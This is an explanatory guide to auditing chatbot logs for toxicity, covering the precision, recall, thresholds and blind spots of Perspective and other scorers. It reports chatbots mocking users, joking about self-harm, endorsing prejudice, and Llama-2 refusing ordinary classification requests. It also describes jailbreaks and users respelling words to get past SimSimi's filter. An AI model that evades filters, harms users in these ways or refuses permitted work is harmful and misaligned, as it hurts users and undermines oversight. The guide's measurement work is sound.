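| Non-toxic query, non-toxic reply | 66.64% | 69.15% |

BlenderBot-small was more likely to give a toxic reply to a toxic query than to a non-toxic one. It did so for 11.3% of toxic queries (3.17 ÷ 28.15) and 7.3% of non-toxic queries (5.21 ÷ 71.85). Most of its toxic replies still followed non-toxic queries, because toxic queries made up only 28.15% of the total. The difference in rates was larger for TwitterBot, which gave toxic replies to 15.3% of toxic queries and 3.7% of non-toxic ones.

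The rates also depended heavily on the queries. About 2% of BlenderBot-small's replies to comments from Reddit's politics forum were toxic, compared with 8.4% of its replies to the 4chan comments. Most messages from ordinary users are unlike either kind of comment, so neither figure estimates how often the chatbot would be toxic in normal use.

"Non-toxic" here only means that the score was below 0.5. One query in that category, "Is he really a Jew or not?", scored 0.491. Many people would find it hostile, and a slightly lower threshold would have moved the exchange to a different row of the table.

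To check Perspective, three of the researchers labelled 950 queries and replies from their experiments and used the majority label. By those labels, nearly half of the sentences Perspective flagged were not toxic (precision 0.53), and it missed more than a third of the toxic ones (recall 0.64). A classifier built for dialogue had a higher precision of 0.78 but a recall of 0.27. A third scorer, ToxicBert, made the same decision as Perspective on 96% of sentences, yet its precision was 0.43. Two scorers can agree this often because most sentences are harmless and neither flags them, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right about the toxic ones.

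*Why So Toxic?* concludes that Perspective was accurate enough for its purposes. This is more convincing for the overall share of toxic replies, where false flags and misses partly cancel out, than for the four categories, which require correct labels for both the query and the reply. Whenever Perspective missed a toxic query, a toxic reply to it was counted as "non-toxic query, toxic reply". An auditor who sorts a real log this way should have people check some exchanges from each category.

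Establishing whether the user or the chatbot was toxic first is even harder. Yan and colleagues found that conversations with more toxic user messages also had more toxic replies on all five services, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. They conclude that toxic users elicit toxic replies, but the same correlations could arise if the chatbot was toxic first, or if both were writing a violent story.

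Chu and colleagues concluded from the order of messages in their screenshots that users overwhelmingly initiate harmful dialogue. In the first turn, 827 users and 679 chatbots crossed the threshold for harassment. But in the second turn 780 chatbots and 529 users did, and over the first four turns the total was higher for chatbots, at 2,339, than for users, at 1,947. A screenshot also shows only part of a conversation, so its first message may be a response to something the user cropped out, and finding out who began requires the complete log.

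### Splitting long messages

Because of Perspective's 501-character limit, an auditor has to split most chatbot replies before scoring them. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual test of language models, cut texts only at 20 kilobytes, which it gives as the most the API accepts, and used the API's single score for the whole text. If the 501-character limit applied, the scores for long texts reflected only their openings. An auditor can check any scorer for this problem by adding an insult to the end of a long, harmless text and seeing whether the score changes.

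The auditor then has to combine the scores of the pieces. Suppose a 2,400-character reply is split into five pieces that score 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.80 and 0.05. The maximum is 0.80 and the mean is 0.20, so with a threshold of 0.5, an auditor who uses the maximum would flag the reply, but one who uses the mean would not. The four polite paragraphs lower the mean without making the abuse in the other paragraph any less serious.

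Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) report in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* that averaging the Perspective scores of a long document's chunks does not give accurate results, so they treated each chunk as a separate item. The 501-character limit may have contributed to the problem. If the score for a whole document reflected only its opening, the average over all its chunks would not necessarily match it.

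Taking the maximum score also makes false flags more likely in longer messages, because each extra piece can be wrongly flagged. If a scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 4.9% of harmless replies with five pieces and 18% of those with twenty. At this error rate, if user messages are one piece long and chatbot replies are five, the chatbot will look almost five times as toxic as the users even if everything in the log is harmless.

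The same effect makes some published test results look alarming. Pozzobon and colleagues describe a standard measure, toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 generated continuations scores above 0.5. A model that wrote a toxic continuation 1% of the time, independently of the prompt, would have a toxicity probability of 22%. The measure is useful for comparing models in the same test, but it can't be compared with a flag rate from a log, where each user message normally gets one reply.

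An auditor can use the maximum score to decide which messages people should read. The share of flagged pieces is fairer for comparing users with chatbots, provided the pieces are of similar length.

### Setting the threshold

Researchers who use Perspective commonly set the threshold at 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. ModsysML's *Google*, a software guide that reproduces notes from Jigsaw's documentation, recommends that social scientists studying harassment try 0.7 or 0.9. It recommends 0.9 or 0.95 for filtering toxic text out of training data, because lower thresholds increase the risk of bias. Hartmann and colleagues complain that researchers often do not report the threshold.

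A better method is to choose the threshold using labelled messages from the same source. Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021) did this for 58.5 million tweets in *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*. They drew 3,000 tweets at random and checked that their scores were distributed like those of the full dataset. Three crowd workers then labelled each sampled tweet as toxic or non-toxic using Perspective's definition, and the researchers used the majority label.

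The researchers used 600 of the labelled tweets to choose a threshold that balanced precision and recall, 0.531, and tested it on the other 2,400. Testing on separate tweets matters because a threshold partly fits the chance features of the tweets used to choose it, so it will perform better on them than on new ones. On the test tweets, the threshold gave an accuracy of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.63. These rose to 0.91 and 0.73 on the tweets where all three workers had agreed, so many of the apparent errors were on tweets that people also disagreed about.

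Saveski and colleagues also repeated their analyses with thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7 and found the same patterns. Any auditor can easily do the same. But the study examined relationships, such as whether toxic replies tend to come from strangers, and these can hold even when a change of threshold greatly alters the flag rate. An auditor who wants to report a rate should give it at several thresholds.

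Aleksandric, Pankaj and colleagues (2023), in *Sadness, Anger, or Anxiety*, chose 0.6 in a less convincing way. They labelled 943 tweets and picked the threshold with the highest accuracy, 95%. But only 64 tweets were toxic, so a program that flagged nothing would have been right 93.2% of the time. Thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 were each 94% accurate, which is only about nine fewer tweets classified correctly. They also measured accuracy on the tweets they had used to choose the threshold. Comparing precision and recall at each threshold would have been more informative.

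Auditors should not reuse a threshold from Twitter on a chat log, because chatbots write longer and more polite messages than Twitter users do, and Jigsaw has changed its models since 2021. User messages and chatbot replies may also need different thresholds. When harm is rare, a random sample will not contain enough harmful messages to tune a threshold. The auditor then has to label extra high-scoring messages and correct for this oversampling when calculating precision and recall.

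The right balance between false flags and misses depends on how the threshold will be used. If people will read everything above it, a low threshold wastes some of their time but misses less harmful content. If the auditor plans to publish the flag rate without further reading, false flags matter as much as misses.

### Choosing what people will read

The scores can help decide which messages people read, but reading only the highest-scoring ones leaves the scorer's misses undiscovered. The main options have different uses:

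| Messages to read | What they are good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those with the highest scores | Finding open abuse and measuring precision | They cannot reveal what the scorer missed |
| A random sample of the whole log | Estimating prevalence without relying on the scorer | It contains few harmful messages when harm is rare |
| A random sample from each band of scores | Measuring both precision and recall | Rates need adjusting for the size of each band |
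| Those with another sign of trouble, such as an upset user | Finding harm that the scorer misses | They cannot give a rate for the whole log |

Users' reactions can help identify harmful replies that Perspective scores low. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?*, the study of the chatbot Comment Robert, found the chatbot's mocking jokes by looking for cases in which users had expressed discomfort, anger or distress afterwards, especially where Perspective's scores were low. A reader who started with the highest scores might never have reached these jokes. But because the study selected for upset users, the share of harmful replies in its selection is a poor guide to how often the chatbot upset people.

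The records that people could donate for *Bowling with ChatGPT* included their ratings of individual replies, so an auditor could start with the replies users disliked. This would work less well for finding flattery or encouragement of a delusion, which the user may have rated highly.

ModsysML reproduces advice that a publisher with many moderators might spend extra time on comments scoring between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model's predictions are uncertain. In an audit, labels from this range help most with setting the threshold, but they won't reveal much covert toxicity because a polite but harmful reply can score near zero.

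Most auditors will need some messages from every score band, including the lowest, and a separate set chosen for other reasons. They should record how they chose each message and its chance of selection, because nobody can later work out a rate for the whole log without this information. Readers should also get the turns before and after each message, which Perspective does not take into account.

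## How well do the scores agree with people on chatbot conversations?

At the threshold of 0.7 that many researchers use, Perspective misses most of the messages to chatbots that people consider toxic. The clearest evidence comes from ToxicChat, a set of user messages that Lin and colleagues labelled, in which Perspective missed about 97% of the toxic messages. The same researchers found its lowest scores reliable enough to decide which messages could skip manual review. Most of the evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and later studies have rarely checked Perspective against human labels.

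### How people labelled ToxicChat

Lin and colleagues took a random sample of what people typed into the Vicuna demo between 30 March and 12 April 2023. They kept only English messages of at least three words, and only the first message of each conversation. Four of the researchers labelled the messages as toxic or non-toxic, using an existing definition of offensive language.

All four labelers began with the same 720 messages, and their agreement was 96.11%. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because 93% of the messages were harmless. Two people who labeled messages toxic at random, at the same rate, would agree about 87% of the time. If the 96.11% is an average over pairs of labelers, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.71. This is good agreement, but it means the labelers still disagreed about a fair number of the toxic messages.

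For the rest of the data, the team first used Perspective to remove messages with very low scores. Two people labelled each remaining message and discussed any disagreement, and the team then used GPT-4 to look for toxic messages they had missed. After a second round of hand labelling, the dataset had 10,166 messages, of which 7.10% were toxic. Lin and colleagues report in their summary that people read 5,634 of the messages. The others count as non-toxic because of their low Perspective scores.

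The toxic messages include jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a chatbot into writing something it would normally refuse to. These make up 1.75% of the dataset, or about a quarter of its toxic messages, and many contain no offensive words. They don't explain Perspective's poor result, because its overall figures imply that it caught only about 3% of the other toxic messages, compared with 1.2% of the jailbreaks.

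### What four scorers caught

Lin and colleagues tested two commercial services and two open-source models on half the dataset. They used the recommended settings, including a threshold of 0.7 for Perspective, to avoid tuning the scorers to their own data. ToxDectRoberta was trained on tweets, and HateBERT on posts in Reddit communities that Reddit later banned. The last column of the table, which is not from the study, applies the identity from the first section (prevalence × recall ÷ precision) to a log in which 7.1% of messages are toxic.

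| Scorer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 90.9% | 2.7% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 84.3% | 11.7% | 20.6% | 1.0% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% | 34.6% | 2.1% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 11.6% | 87% |

HateBERT has by far the highest recall, but only because it flagged nearly every message. Flagging 87% of messages at random would have caught more of the toxic ones.

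Perspective's high precision is based on very few messages. The test half contained roughly 360 toxic messages, and a recall of 2.7% means Perspective caught about 10 of them. Its precision of 90.9% would match 10 correct flags out of 11, and one more false flag would have lowered it to 83%. The recall figure is more reliable, because even if Perspective had caught twice as many toxic messages, it would still have missed about 95% of them.

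Lin and colleagues calculated these figures only on the part of the test set that people had labelled, so toxic messages that the initial filter had wrongly discarded were not counted as misses. They estimated that the filter lost about 1 toxic message in 48. Adding those back would lower Perspective's recall only slightly, from 2.7% to about 2.6%.

### How 7.1% becomes 0.2%

In a log of 10,000 messages with the same share of toxic messages as ToxicChat, people would judge 710 toxic. If Perspective performed as it did on ToxicChat, it would catch 2.7% of these, or about 19. With a precision of 90.9%, it would flag about 21 messages in all, including two harmless ones.

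The flag rate would be 0.2%, about one thirty-fourth of the true rate. An auditor who read all 21 flagged messages would find that 19 were toxic, and could easily conclude that the scorer was working well, because the 691 toxic messages it missed would not be among them.

The auditor also could not assume that an unflagged message was non-toxic, because 6.9% of the 9,979 unflagged messages would be toxic, compared with 7.1% of the whole log.

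### Why the ranking can be useful when the threshold fails

Perspective did much better as a filter. Lin and colleagues sorted the 720 trial messages by score and looked for a cut-off below which almost all were harmless, allowing an error of 1%. The cut-off was about 0.037 (10^−1.43). Discarding everything below it reduced the labelling by about 60%. The same rule applied to the scores from OpenAI's Moderation API would have reduced it by only 40%.

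The estimated loss of 1 toxic message in 48 is probably somewhat optimistic, because they measured it on the same trial messages they had used to choose the cut-off. It is also imprecise because there were so few toxic messages, and a true loss of 1 in 10 would not be surprising. The filter would still be worth using at that rate, since it would keep nine-tenths of the toxic messages and remove more than half of the reading.

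Combining the results for the two cut-offs gives a rough picture of where the toxic messages lie in the log of 10,000:

| Perspective score | Messages | Toxic messages | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.037 | 6,070 | 15 | 0.2% |
| From 0.037 to just under 0.7 | 3,909 | 676 | 17% |
| 0.7 or above | 21 | 19 | 91% |

The share of toxic messages rises steeply with the score, so ranking messages by score is informative. But about 95% of the toxic messages fall in the middle band, and a threshold depends on the scores' values, not just their order. If every toxic message in a log scored 0.3 and every harmless one 0.02, the ranking would be perfect, but a threshold of 0.7 would catch none of the toxic messages.

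Lin and colleagues report that higher scores generally meant more toxicity, but no threshold separated the toxic trial messages well from the harmless ones. Lowering the threshold would therefore greatly increase recall but considerably reduce precision. With a threshold of 0.037, more than four out of five messages scoring above the threshold are harmless.

*Llama Guard* (2023), which introduced a moderation model from Meta, measured this trade-off across all thresholds using the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision as the threshold is lowered. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of toxic messages in the test set. On ToxicChat, Perspective scored 0.532, OpenAI's scorer 0.588 and Llama Guard 0.626. The test took Perspective's highest score across six attributes for each message, including insult and threat, rather than the toxicity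 score alone.

By this measure, Perspective ranks messages far better than chance and only slightly worse than OpenAI's scorer. At the thresholds the two companies recommend, though, OpenAI's scorer had an F1 almost four times as high. Much of that difference must therefore come from the choice of thresholds.

The ToxicChat result also qualifies the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, in which a high-scoring message in a log with little toxicity had a fairly low chance of being toxic. At a prevalence of 7.1%, the formula gives a message scoring 0.8 a 23% chance of being toxic, but in ToxicChat about 10 of the 11 messages scoring 0.7 or more were toxic. The formula assumed that a log's messages resemble the comments Jigsaw used to adjust the scores, and the ToxicChat messages evidently did not. Harmless messages to Vicuna hardly ever scored high, and most of the toxic ones scored low. An auditor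 could not have predicted either fact without labelling some messages from the log.

### The gain from training on chat messages

To find out whether the problem lay in the scorers' training data, Lin and colleagues trained the same small language model, RoBERTa-base, on different datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat. They repeated each run five times and averaged the results.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
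|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Twitter | 22.6% | 15.9% | 18.6% |
| Jigsaw's labelled comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 28.4% |
| *RealToxicityPrompts* | 36.9% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
| ConvAbuse (conversations with three earlier chatbots) | 59.5% | 46.7% | 51.6% |
| Six older datasets combined | 50.2% | 37.2% | 42.7% |
| ToxicChat's own training half | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1% |

A small model reached an F1 of 72.1%, which shows that the labelers applied their standard consistently enough for a program to learn it. Training on the six older datasets together gave worse results than training on ConvAbuse alone, so more data of the wrong kind didn't help. Adding the reply from the chatbot, Vicuna, to the model's input raised F1 only to 72.6%, which is within the variation between runs.

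Lin and colleagues attribute the gain to the difference between chatbot messages and social media posts. That difference probably explains most of it, but the model trained on ToxicChat had another advantage. The same four people labelled both its training data and its test data, so it learned their idea of toxicity as well as the style of the messages. Another company's reviewers might judge toxicity differently, and the model would then predict their labels less accurately.

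The toxicity labels in *RealToxicityPrompts* are Perspective scores, yet a model trained on them detected 67.5% of the toxic messages, while Perspective itself detected 2.7%. The most likely explanation is again the threshold.

### Small talk with SimSimi

ToxicChat comes from a demo that drew people trying out a new language model. SimSimi, a small-talk chatbot running since 2002, gets very different messages. Song, Hong and colleagues analysed 6,254,261 pairs of a user's message and SimSimi's answer (*Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform*, 2024). Nobody had labelled these, so the researchers tested on 40,152 other pairs, which users had written to teach the chatbot how to reply. Ten SimSimi users judged each pair, and 25.38% of the pairs counted as offensive. The share in live conversations may differ, because people may teach a chatbot ruder things than they say to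 it.

The study did not test Perspective, but it trained several models on Jigsaw's labelled Wikipedia comments, which were also part of Perspective's training data, and tested them on other text. Its F1 figures are averages over the offensive and inoffensive classes, so a program that never flags anything still gets more than 0.4, and the figures are not comparable with those for ToxicChat.

| Model trained on Wikipedia comments | F1 on Wikipedia comments | F1 on SimSimi pairs | F1 on ConvAbuse |
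|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 0.475 | 0.427 | 0.459 |
| Word frequencies | 0.684 | 0.495 | 0.644 |
| BERT, a language model | 0.708 | 0.645 | 0.803 |
| SimMask, the study's own method | 0.749 | 0.711 | 0.811 |

Every model did worse on SimSimi than on the kind of comments it was trained on, and the word-frequency model was nearly useless. The language models' performance dropped much less. BERT and SimMask even did better on ConvAbuse than on Wikipedia, which suggests that models trained on comments can sometimes work on chatbot conversations. Open abuse of a chatbot may read much like open abuse of another commenter.

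Song and colleagues also found that users change their spelling to get past filters. In 5.1% of the live pairs, SimSimi's filter detected something inappropriate and blocked an answer. Users then retried with a slightly altered spelling 26,930 times, and 73.55% of these attempts got a normal answer. The log of a filtered service therefore contains offensive messages with disguised spellings, which a scorer that depends on recognisable words may also miss.

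### What OpenAI's scorer left unflagged

The next two datasets used other scorers but have the same problem, that harmful conversations can go unflagged and uncounted. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 language models, collected between April and August 2023 from the Vicuna demo and a related website. OpenAI's Moderation API flagged at least one message in 54,427 of them, or about 5%. The researchers read sample conversations and found many harmful ones that the API had not flagged, and they warn that the true share is probably higher.

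They then chose 110 messages that the API had not flagged, labelled them by hand, and found that 85 were toxic. They asked several models to assign the messages to five categories, such as harassment or self-harm, and measured the F1 score across all categories combined. A newer version of OpenAI's scorer reached 0.36 and GPT-4 reached 0.71. Llama-2-7B-chat scored zero because it refused nearly every request to classify a message.

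This test used only hard cases, so the newer version's 0.36 is weak evidence of how it would perform on a whole log. Zheng and colleagues picked messages that the previous version had missed, so that version's recall on the toxic ones was necessarily zero. The 85 messages do show that the previous version missed toxic content, and that a different model could recognise many of those messages from the text alone. It is unknown how many more the million conversations contain, because nobody labelled a random sample of the unflagged ones.

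WildChat allows a rough upper limit on recall, because two scorers rated the same turns. The table gives the results of Zhao and colleagues.

| Flagged by | User turns | Chatbot turns |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 8.12% | 3.91% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| Both | 3.73% | 2.50% |
| Either | 10.46% | 6.58% |

Only about 36% of the flagged user turns had a flag from both scorers. Most of the flags from only one scorer were correct. If nearly all of them were, OpenAI's scorer found at most 58% of the toxic user turns (6.05 ÷ 10.46), and Detoxify at most 78%. Their true recall must be lower, since there will be toxic turns that neither scorer flagged.

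A ceiling of 58% is compatible with the 11.7% that the same company's scorer achieved on ToxicChat, but the true figure for WildChat may well be higher than 11.7%. Nearly nine-tenths of the user turns the scorer flagged in WildChat were sexual, and explicit sexual text is easier to recognise than a veiled request. Zhao and colleagues recommend using several scorers to raise recall. This helps an auditor find more harmful messages, but it cannot show how many remain.

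### Scores for chatbot replies

ToxicChat has labels only for users' messages, and good tests on chatbot replies are scarcer. The human check by Si and colleagues, described earlier, included some replies, and Perspective's recall was 0.64. But the texts were Reddit and 4chan comments and short replies to them, which are much closer to Perspective's training data.

*Llama Guard* also reports a test on replies, using Meta's own test set. Perspective did about equally well on replies and user prompts, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.699 for replies and 0.728 for prompts. Its scores varied widely by kind of harm, from 0.558 for violent and hateful replies to only 0.093 for replies about self-harm. On the self-harm replies, OpenAI's scorer got 0.666 and Llama Guard got 0.943, though Llama Guard had the advantage of being trained on the same categories.

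On this test, the scores helped very little in distinguishing replies that encourage self-harm from harmless ones. This is more a limit of what Perspective covers than a mistake, since it has no attribute for self-harm.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*Temporal Dynamics of Harmful Speech in Chatbot–User Dialogues* (2025) is the largest recent use of Perspective on chat logs, but it has no human check of the scores. It scored about 8.8 million user messages to SimSimi and 610,837 from WildChat and, with a threshold of 0.7, counted 4.02% and 0.83% of them as toxic, respectively. Its overall rates of harmful speech, 7.72% and 1.39%, add up the separate attributes. They overstate the share of messages with any flag because a message that scores high for both toxicity and profanity counts twice.

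To support its threshold, the study cites earlier work that used values around 0.7 to balance precision and recall. One of the works it cites is ToxicChat, where a threshold of 0.7 gave a recall of 2.7%.

The 0.83% for WildChat is far below the rates that Zhao and colleagues got from Detoxify and OpenAI's scorer, although the newer study used only English messages from five countries. Correcting the figure with the precision and recall from ToxicChat gives 0.83% × 0.909 ÷ 0.027, or 28%, which is hard to believe. Perspective's recall was probably higher on WildChat than on ToxicChat, but nobody knows by how much. Error rates measured on one log do not apply to another, so a later section explains how to measure them on the log being studied.

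The comparison between the two services has the same weakness. SimSimi's flag rate is nearly five times WildChat's, which the study attributes to SimSimi's anonymous and playful setting. The setting may be the reason, but the messages also differ. Those sent to SimSimi are short and often openly rude, while many WildChat prompts are long instructions, of which Perspective may score only the first 501 characters. If Perspective's recall is therefore higher for SimSimi, the real difference between the services is smaller than the difference in flag rates.

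*Optimus* (2025), a study of how to keep toxicity out of chatbots during fine-tuning, compared Perspective with labelled data. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective's average F1 was 70%, and OpenAI's scorer averaged 74.5%. These figures are much higher than those from ToxicChat, but they are weak evidence that Perspective would do well on an ordinary log. One of the test sets had 12,000 toxic and 12,000 non-toxic texts, and a program that flags everything in an evenly split set gets an F1 of 67%.

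Newer scorers can give results that differ as much as those of older ones. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) ran three of them on the same 258 therapy dialogues. OpenAI's scorer flagged 2% of the material as unsafe, Google's ShieldGemma 1% and Llama Guard 3 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for specialised advice, which covers medical, legal and financial guidance. Therapists' suggestions easily fall into this category. Without it, Llama Guard's rate would be around 3%, close to the other two.

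Large language models can now do better than any of the 2023 scorers, though results vary widely. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 of them on sorting 2,123 conversations with the companion chatbot Replika into eight kinds of harm and a harmless category. Accuracy ranged from 26% to about 86%. The higher figure is probably too high, because the one human labeler revised the labels after seeing the models' answers. Before that revision, Cohen's kappa between the labeler and the models' most common answer was 0.59. The test also included only conversations that at least four of six models had already classified as unsafe, so it cannot measure how much harm such models miss.

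## Which messages do the scores get wrong, and why?

Perspective tends to miss harm expressed in polite language and to flag harmless messages that contain swear words, slurs or the names of minority groups. Both errors arise because it scores each text in isolation and largely by its wording.

### The jokes of Comment Robert

Comment Robert is a chatbot that comments unprompted on people's posts on Weibo, a large Chinese social network. By June 2025 it had more than 1.7 million followers. Its comments range from kind to harsh, and users who get strange ones share screenshots in the Robert Victims Alliance, a community with over 390,000 members.

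*Is AI mingling or bullying me?* analyses about 4,100 exchanges that users submitted to this community between 31 January and 31 December 2024. After the researchers extracted the text from the screenshots and separated the user's post, Robert's comment and the user's reaction, 3,946 usable exchanges remained. Perspective gave Robert's comments consistently low average scores for toxicity and insult.

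But users had complained that Robert was harsh, so the researchers also read some of the exchanges themselves, mainly those that had upset the user. They found that Robert often joked along with or endorsed what users had written, even when the user mentioned self-harm. In the worst example, an early version of the chatbot answered a complaint about a confiscation with a joke that suggested another way for the user to injure themselves. In other cases, Robert repeatedly answered ordinary posts with exaggerated praise or irony, which the users took as mockery. The researchers call this covert toxicity.

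The study shows that Perspective can miss serious harm in a chatbot's replies, but not how often it does. Users chose which exchanges to submit, presumably the funniest and most upsetting ones. The researchers do not report how many exchanges they read or how much different readers agreed. The readers also knew how each user had reacted, which may have made them quicker to see mockery in an ambiguous comment. These limitations do not affect the self-injury example, which is plainly harmful.

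The low averages are also less informative than they look, and the study does not publish the figures. If 39 of Robert's comments (1%) had scored 0.9 and the rest 0.02, the average would still have been below 0.03. Slang may also explain some of the low scores, since the researchers found that language tools handled Weibo slang poorly.

Low averages can also be correct. Zheng, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *AUGESC*, used a language model to write 65,000 conversations in which one speaker comforts another. Their average Perspective toxicity score was 0.06, and the highest average for any of Perspective's six main attributes was 0.11, for threat. Students rated 60 of the conversations for unsafe content, and the few they did not rate entirely safe only touched on sensitive topics, such as drinking. But if 5% of all the conversations had contained real harm, a random sample this small would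 have missed all of it about one time in twenty.

### Why a harmful message can score low

Whether a message is harmful sometimes depends on the previous turn, which Perspective does not take into account. "That sounds like a sensible decision" is a harmless reply to a user who plans to go to bed earlier, but not to one who has stopped taking their heart medicine.

A chatbot can also do harm by agreeing with a prejudiced user. For example, a user claims that everyone from a certain country is a thief, and the chatbot replies, "I've noticed that too." The user's message may well get a high score because it states the prejudice. An auditor who scores the two sides separately would record a toxic user and a polite chatbot, even though the chatbot endorsed the prejudice.

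Politely worded advice can be dangerous because of facts the conversation doesn't mention. For example, a parent might ask how to soothe a four-month-old's cough, and the chatbot might recommend a spoonful of honey, which can give babies botulism. Showing the whole conversation to a scorer or a human reader would not help unless they knew this about honey. Detecting such advice therefore calls for readers with specialist knowledge as well as more context.

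Users' requests can be harmful without any rude words. For example, a user might politely ask for a story in which a retired burglar teaches his grandson how to enter a neighbour's house without leaving traces. Any harm would come from the answer. Perspective was trained on online comments, which contain few such requests, and this probably explains part of its low recall on ToxicChat. People can also find these requests hard to judge, because the user may really be writing a crime novel.

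### A test of context-dependent harm

*On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduces DiaSafety, a dataset built to test the first two problems and part of the third. It contains 11,492 message-reply pairs, and about 45% of the replies are unsafe. Crowd workers first saw each reply alone, and the team kept only those that seemed safe. The team then labelled these replies again alongside the preceding message, using crowd workers for three kinds of harm and automatic classifiers for the other two.

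The table shows how several scorers did on the test set. Perspective and Detoxify, the open-source scorer, normally take a single text, so Sun and colleagues tested them once on the reply alone and once on the message and reply joined. "Build it, break it, fix it" and "Bot-Adversarial Dialogue" are earlier classifiers designed to take account of conversation.

| Scorer | Text it received | Precision | Recall | Safe replies wrongly flagged |
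|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 46.6% | 49.8% | 48.1% |
| Perspective | Reply | 61.5% | 6.3% | 3.3% |
| Perspective | Message and reply | 53.8% | 62.3% | 45.1% |
| Detoxify | Reply | 65.9% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Detoxify | Message and reply | 55.3% | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| Build it, break it, fix it | Message and reply | 55.8% | 55.9% | 37.3% |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | Message and reply | 65.9% | 58.3% | 25.5% |
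| Classifier trained on DiaSafety | Message and reply | 83.6% | 85.8% | 14.1% |

When given only the reply, Perspective missed about 94% of the unsafe replies. The dataset's construction partly guarantees this low recall, because Sun and colleagues had removed every reply that scored above 0.3 on Detoxify and every reply that crowd workers found unsafe by itself. The figure therefore applies only to harm that depends on context, not to all harmful replies in an ordinary log. Nobody has measured what share of the harm in real logs depends on context.

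Adding the previous message raised Perspective's recall to 62.3%, but Perspective also wrongly flagged 45.1% of the safe replies. Sun and colleagues suggest that the higher recall comes from toxic language in the previous messages. If so, the user's message often triggered the flag, and Perspective would flag a chatbot that objected to a racist remark as readily as one that agreed. At these error rates, the method would be close to useless on a log in which 1% of replies were harmful. About one flagged reply in 72 would be harmful, compared with one in 100 if the auditor picked replies at random. With the 501-character limit, a long message might also keep the reply from affecting the score at all.

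The two classifiers designed for conversation did only somewhat better, so access to the context is not enough. A classifier also has to learn from examples in which the context changes the correct label. Sun and colleagues trained their own classifier with and without the previous message to see how much it contributes. The table gives the F1 for each kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | What the chatbot does | F1, reply alone | F1, message and reply |
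|---|---|---|---|
| Offending the user | Mocks the user or returns an insult | 63.0% | 85.2% |
| Ignoring a risk | Overlooks or worsens a danger to the user's health | 59.2% | 77.2% |
| Unauthorised expertise | Gives medical advice without being qualified | 90.9% | 94.5% |
| Agreeing with toxicity | Supports something hateful or violent that the user wrote | 80.9% | 94.5% |
| Biased opinion | Speaks ill of people because of their race, gender or religion | 48.6% | 66.0% |

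Context helped with every kind of harm, but only slightly with medical advice, which is usually recognisable from the reply alone. The classifier also did fairly well on some other harms without context. Missing context therefore explains only part of Perspective's failure, and the rest is probably due to training that never covered these harms. The classifier's results may somewhat overstate how well it detects harm. Many of the unsafe medical replies came from a collection of medical consultations, and some of the safe replies to distressed people came from a collection of empathetic responses, so the classifier may have learned to recognise where a text came from.

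Auditors can draw only limited conclusions from the dataset, because most of the conversations come from Reddit and the chatbot replies come from models that are now very old. The medical category also counts any advice from a general-purpose chatbot as unsafe, even if it is correct, which few auditors would do today. People also found some of the categories hard to apply. For replies that ignore a risk, agreement between the crowd workers after correcting for chance was only 0.24, so a different group might well have labelled many of these replies differently.

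Counting harm that depends on context can change which chatbot looks safer. Sun and colleagues gave messages from DiaSafety to three early chatbots and checked the replies with Detoxify and their own classifier. Among the largest versions, 18.3% of Plato-2's replies were openly unsafe, compared with 6.7% of DialoGPT's, so an auditor who scored only the wording would have chosen DialoGPT. But DialoGPT did worse once context counted. It ignored a risk in 40.3% of its replies to the relevant messages, compared with 10.9% for Plato-2, and it agreed with toxic statements more than twice as often. The messages tended to provoke unsafe replies, so these percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use.

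### What people change their minds about when they see the context

Human labelers who also see messages in isolation will make some of the same mistakes. When researchers had people label the same texts with and without the preceding conversation, context made Wikipedia comments look more toxic on balance, but made tweets look less toxic.

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. The label changed for 13 comments; nine became toxic and four became non-toxic. For example, "Great argument!" looks like praise until you see that it replies to a comment calling someone stupid. In a larger experiment, people judged 0.6% of 10,000 comments toxic without context, and 1.5% of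 a different 10,000 toxic with it.

*Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) reports that crowd workers judged 18% of 8,018 tweets abusive when they saw each tweet alone, but 10% when they could read the earlier tweets in the conversation. In one example, a user plans an angry phone call about an unanswered email, and another user swears in reply and says they are hanging up. The reply looks aggressive by itself, but it is a joke that plays along with the first tweet.

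The proportional drop was somewhat larger in longer conversations. The share of tweets judged abusive fell from 20% to 12%, or by about two-fifths, among those with one earlier tweet, and from 14% to 6%, or by more than half, among those with six or more.

Not all of these changes were due to context. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) examined the 1,070 tweets whose labels had changed, about 81% of them from toxic to non-toxic. One of the three researchers judged that the context was necessary for 55% of the changes. In another 21%, the workers were wrong the first time, and in 10% they were wrong the second time, perhaps because the context misled them. The remaining 14% were unclear either way. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests that context mattered for around 7% of the tweets, which is close to the 5% of comments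 in the small Wikipedia experiment.

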